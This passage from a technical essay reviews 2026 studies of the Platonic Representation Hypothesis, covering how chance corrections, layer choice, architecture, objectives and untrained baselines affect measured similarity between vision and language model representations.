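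Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, add a second source of inflation, the number of layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons and two 40-layer models allow 1,600, so deeper models have more chances of a lucky match. To correct both problems, Gröger and colleagues do the following:

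1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, then find the highest score again.
3. Repeat the shuffle many times and set a threshold that chance exceeds only about 5% of the time.
4. Report (score − threshold)/(1 − threshold), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2.

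They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced CKA's correlation with the language models' performance ranking from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that uses only distances between nearby inputs showed no alignment after the correction, so the models shared neighbours but not the distances between them.

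Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge only on local neighbourhoods. A correlation of 0.45 still shows some trend. They describe their result as a lack of evidence for global convergence rather than proof against it.

### Relations and distances

Unlike CKA, shared-neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances. Either difference could explain why only one trend survived. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two differences with a global score that ignores distances. The score counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

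In the six-word example, model A needs five links: one within each of the three pairs, one from dog to car, and one from bus to apple. Model B has the same three links within pairs but joins bus to cat and dog to apple, so the two models share three of their five links.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap was always above chance and generally grew with model size. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared link or neighbour when the models disagreed about its length. A 10% disagreement leaves a weight of 0.91 on their most lenient setting, but less than 0.0001 two settings stricter. This rule was bound to lower the average score, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but the growth with model size also flattened. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, and much less on the distances between them.

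The global half of this conclusion is doubtful. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example, these are the only links that models A and B share. In the real models, they made up about 88% of the shared links. The number of other shared links exceeded chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that it grows with model size. The tree score and the neighbour score also overlap in the data from You and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.968.

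### Does the correction remove a real trend?

In an October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues also question the correction that removed the CKA trend. The best match and the highest chance level can come from different layers. Suppose we compare a vision model with a small and a large language model, using two layers of each.

| | First layer: score (chance level) | Second layer: score (chance level) | Highest score after correction |
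|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.50 (0.10) | 0.30 (0.10) | (0.50 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.44 |
| Large model | 0.60 (0.10) | 0.45 (0.40) | (0.60 − 0.40)/0.60 = 0.33 |

The large model has the better match in its first layer, and the chance level there is no higher. It still scores lower because its second layer raises the threshold for the whole model.

Shi and colleagues derived a formula that predicts chance levels from each model separately, and found that the threshold followed the layer with the highest chance level. They then measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. A trend of 1 means CKA always rises with size, and −1 means it always falls.

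| Family | Trend before correction | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where the score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the corrected trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

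This is a good reason not to treat the loss of the trend as settled, but it doesn't restore the original claim. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. Correcting each pair of layers before taking the maximum should solve the problem in my example's table, but on LLaMA-1 it also reversed the trend, to −0.88, which Shi and colleagues had not predicted. How the data were prepared mattered even more. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activity values before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. So the local trend, which every side accepts, also depends on a technical choice.

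The number of inputs matters as well. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues kept k at 10 and increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384. The typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but the overlap expected by chance fell faster, so the ratio of the two rose from about 2 to about 14. Ten neighbours are 4% of the smaller set and 0.06% of the larger one, so the larger set tests much finer agreement.

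### Thousands of separate runs

The models in these comparisons differ in many ways at once, so Shi and colleagues also trained thousands of very simple learners under controlled conditions to study what makes separate runs agree.

One was a linear autoencoder, which compresses its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. As in the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues described, the distances between its internal representations can change without changing its output. For inputs spread equally over two directions, doubling the representation's scale along one of them lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.86.

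With plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a perfect CKA at any finite amount of data, and none of 500 pairs did with unlimited data. The starting weights determined how far each direction was stretched, so more data could not make the runs agree. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. Very small starting weights also made the runs agree, as did forcing the two matrices to mirror each other.

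In this case, a penalty on the weight norm does produce shared features, up to a rotation. Kolmogorov complexity applied to functions can't explain the difference, because the solutions that best fit a given dataset all compute the same function.

The second experiment tested the effect of the objective. Two learners had to learn which of 256 inputs tend to occur together, using two standard loss functions. With 268 million examples, no pair of runs with different losses ranked all the distances among eight test inputs in the same order, but with 17 billion, 94 of 96 pairs did. The distances themselves never converged, because each loss stretches them differently.

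Image classifiers followed these predictions only partly. With weight decay, all 96 pairs of networks trained on 250,000 images agreed on neighbours and distances. But all 96 pairs also agreed on neighbours without it, which Shi and colleagues had not expected. When they trained image networks with the two different losses, all 64 pairs disagreed even on neighbours, so the objective can matter more than a shared dataset for real networks.

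### Untrained models can be more alike

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 reasoning problems to 14 language models and found that training made the models less similar. If models converge by learning about the world, training should make them more similar.

| | Untrained models | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Average CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Shared nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |

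The width of the models might inflate the CKA figures, but it can't explain the shared neighbours, since the overlap expected by chance is only 0.006. Usama and Chang attribute the similarity of untrained models to their common transformer architecture. The inputs probably contribute too, because a layer with random weights roughly preserves which inputs are close together. Two problems with similar wording can therefore stay close in any untrained model. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the related point that a representation combines a trained model with its input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain alignment.

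Shuffling does not correct for this because it removes the correspondence between inputs, and so also removes any similarity that untrained models would have had. A study of learned convergence therefore needs untrained models as a second baseline. The result does not directly apply to comparisons of images with captions, where the two models receive different inputs.

The low overall CKA between trained models probably comes from their later layers, so training doesn't seem to drive whole models apart. Usama and Chang divided each trained model at the first layer from which they could predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be right. Average CKA was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The earlier layers of trained models were about as similar as untrained models are on average. The later layers prepare the output, and the models have different vocabularies, so some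 of the divergence may have little to do with reasoning.

Usama and Chang also tested whether the models use what they share. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to another model. The classifier was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This is modest evidence because the shared signal was already weak, but it shows why similarity scores should be tested with interventions.

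### Individual features

Similarity scores for whole layers don't show whether two models share particular features. Huh and colleagues cite Dravid and colleagues (2023), who found "Rosetta Neurons", individual units that respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. They also cite Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), who used a trained linear layer to join the first part of one image network to the last part of another. The combined network could perform well even when one of the original networks was trained on photographs of objects and the other on photographs of places. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

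Language models share at least one small mechanism, the induction head. This attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next, so that after "Ada Lovelace" a second "Ada" leads to "Lovelace". In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues reported such heads in transformer language models of many sizes. Usama and Chang expect findings about induction heads to carry over between models, but they infer this from high similarity scores between the models' earlier layers and did not look for the heads. Finding induction heads in different models is stronger evidence of a shared algorithm than a similarity score, because we know the steps the heads carry out. But the heads are useful for any text with repetitions, and attention makes them easy to build, so they could be common without a general preference for short programs.

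Researchers often search for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a candidate feature. According to Shi and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same model from different seeds share only some of their directions. A mismatch between two models' features may therefore come from the autoencoders rather than the models.

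Shi and colleagues also cite Gerasimov and colleagues (2026), who found that the directions that rarely recur are concentrated in smaller subspaces that do recur. This can happen because two perpendicular directions in a plane still describe the same plane after both are rotated 45° within it. The 2015 study of four image classifiers found a similar pattern. Anyone comparing the features of two large models should therefore first measure how consistent the method's results are on one model, and compare subspaces as well as single directions.

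Even matching features may represent different things. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that scores based on how activity varies together cannot determine what a representation is about. The fur and dog detectors that Olah and colleagues described are an example.

### From small tasks to large models

The small tasks offer evidence about algorithms, whereas the Platonic hypothesis concerns representations. Clock addition shows that neither kind of agreement implies the other.

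The two networks that add angles on the 12-hour clock, one in steps of 30° and the other in steps of 150°, use the same algorithm, but their CKA is exactly zero. They also share no nearest neighbours for any hour. For example, the nearest neighbours of hour 0 are 1 and 11 in the first network and 5 and 7 in the second. If both networks instead placed the hours in steps of 30°, but one then added the angles while the other looked up each pair in a table, their CKA and neighbour overlap for that layer would be perfect even though their algorithms differed.

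Shared algorithms on small tasks therefore neither directly support nor count against the claim that large models share features. Small transformers use only a few of the available frequencies, and these differ between runs, but networks that use nearly all the frequencies must use mostly the same ones. A large model that has to handle many tasks might be similarly constrained, as Huh and colleagues' first explanation would suggest, but this can only be tested on large models.

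Similarity between large models could have several causes. Usama and Chang cite experiments by Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) that identified overlap in data and tasks as one. Their own results with untrained models suggest that architecture and inputs also contribute, and the experiments with two losses suggest that the objective does too. Huh and colleagues add that researchers share habits and hardware, and tend to build models that imitate people. To isolate the effect of simplicity, an experimenter would have to hold all of these fixed and change only how strongly training favours simple solutions.

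### Did these studies measure complexity?

None of the main comparisons between large models tested whether a complexity score predicts similarity. Huh and colleagues support their third cause by citing earlier work, including the experiments on random networks by Valle Pérez and colleagues and the theory of Dingle and colleagues. That work is about functions, not internal representations, and it doesn't establish that the simplicity bias grows with model size, as their explanation requires.

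Usama and Chang come closer to the idea but don't measure it. On most of their benchmarks, models were more alike on hard problems, which most of them got wrong, than on easy ones, which most got right. On school mathematics, models were more alike on the easy problems (CKA 0.89) than on the hard ones (0.76). Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has high "algorithmic compressibility", so few methods work and successful models have to share them. They proposed this after seeing the results and say that it needs independent testing. Having few workable methods is also different from having a short one, since a task could have many short solutions or a single long one.

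Shi and colleagues measured the effective number of dimensions in each layer's activity, which could serve as a rough complexity score. They used it to predict chance levels, but not to test whether simpler models are more alike. Their weight-decay experiments directly vary a simplicity penalty, but the clean result comes from a linear autoencoder.

The Pythia models would be a practical place to start, because Urdshals and colleagues have estimated local learning coefficients for models in this family, and Shi and colleagues have measured how similar its members are to vision models. Comparing these results across model sizes would show little, because both change with size. A more useful experiment would be to train many models of one size on the same data to the same loss, vary the weight decay, and check whether pairs of models with lower coefficients share more features than pairs with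 higher ones.
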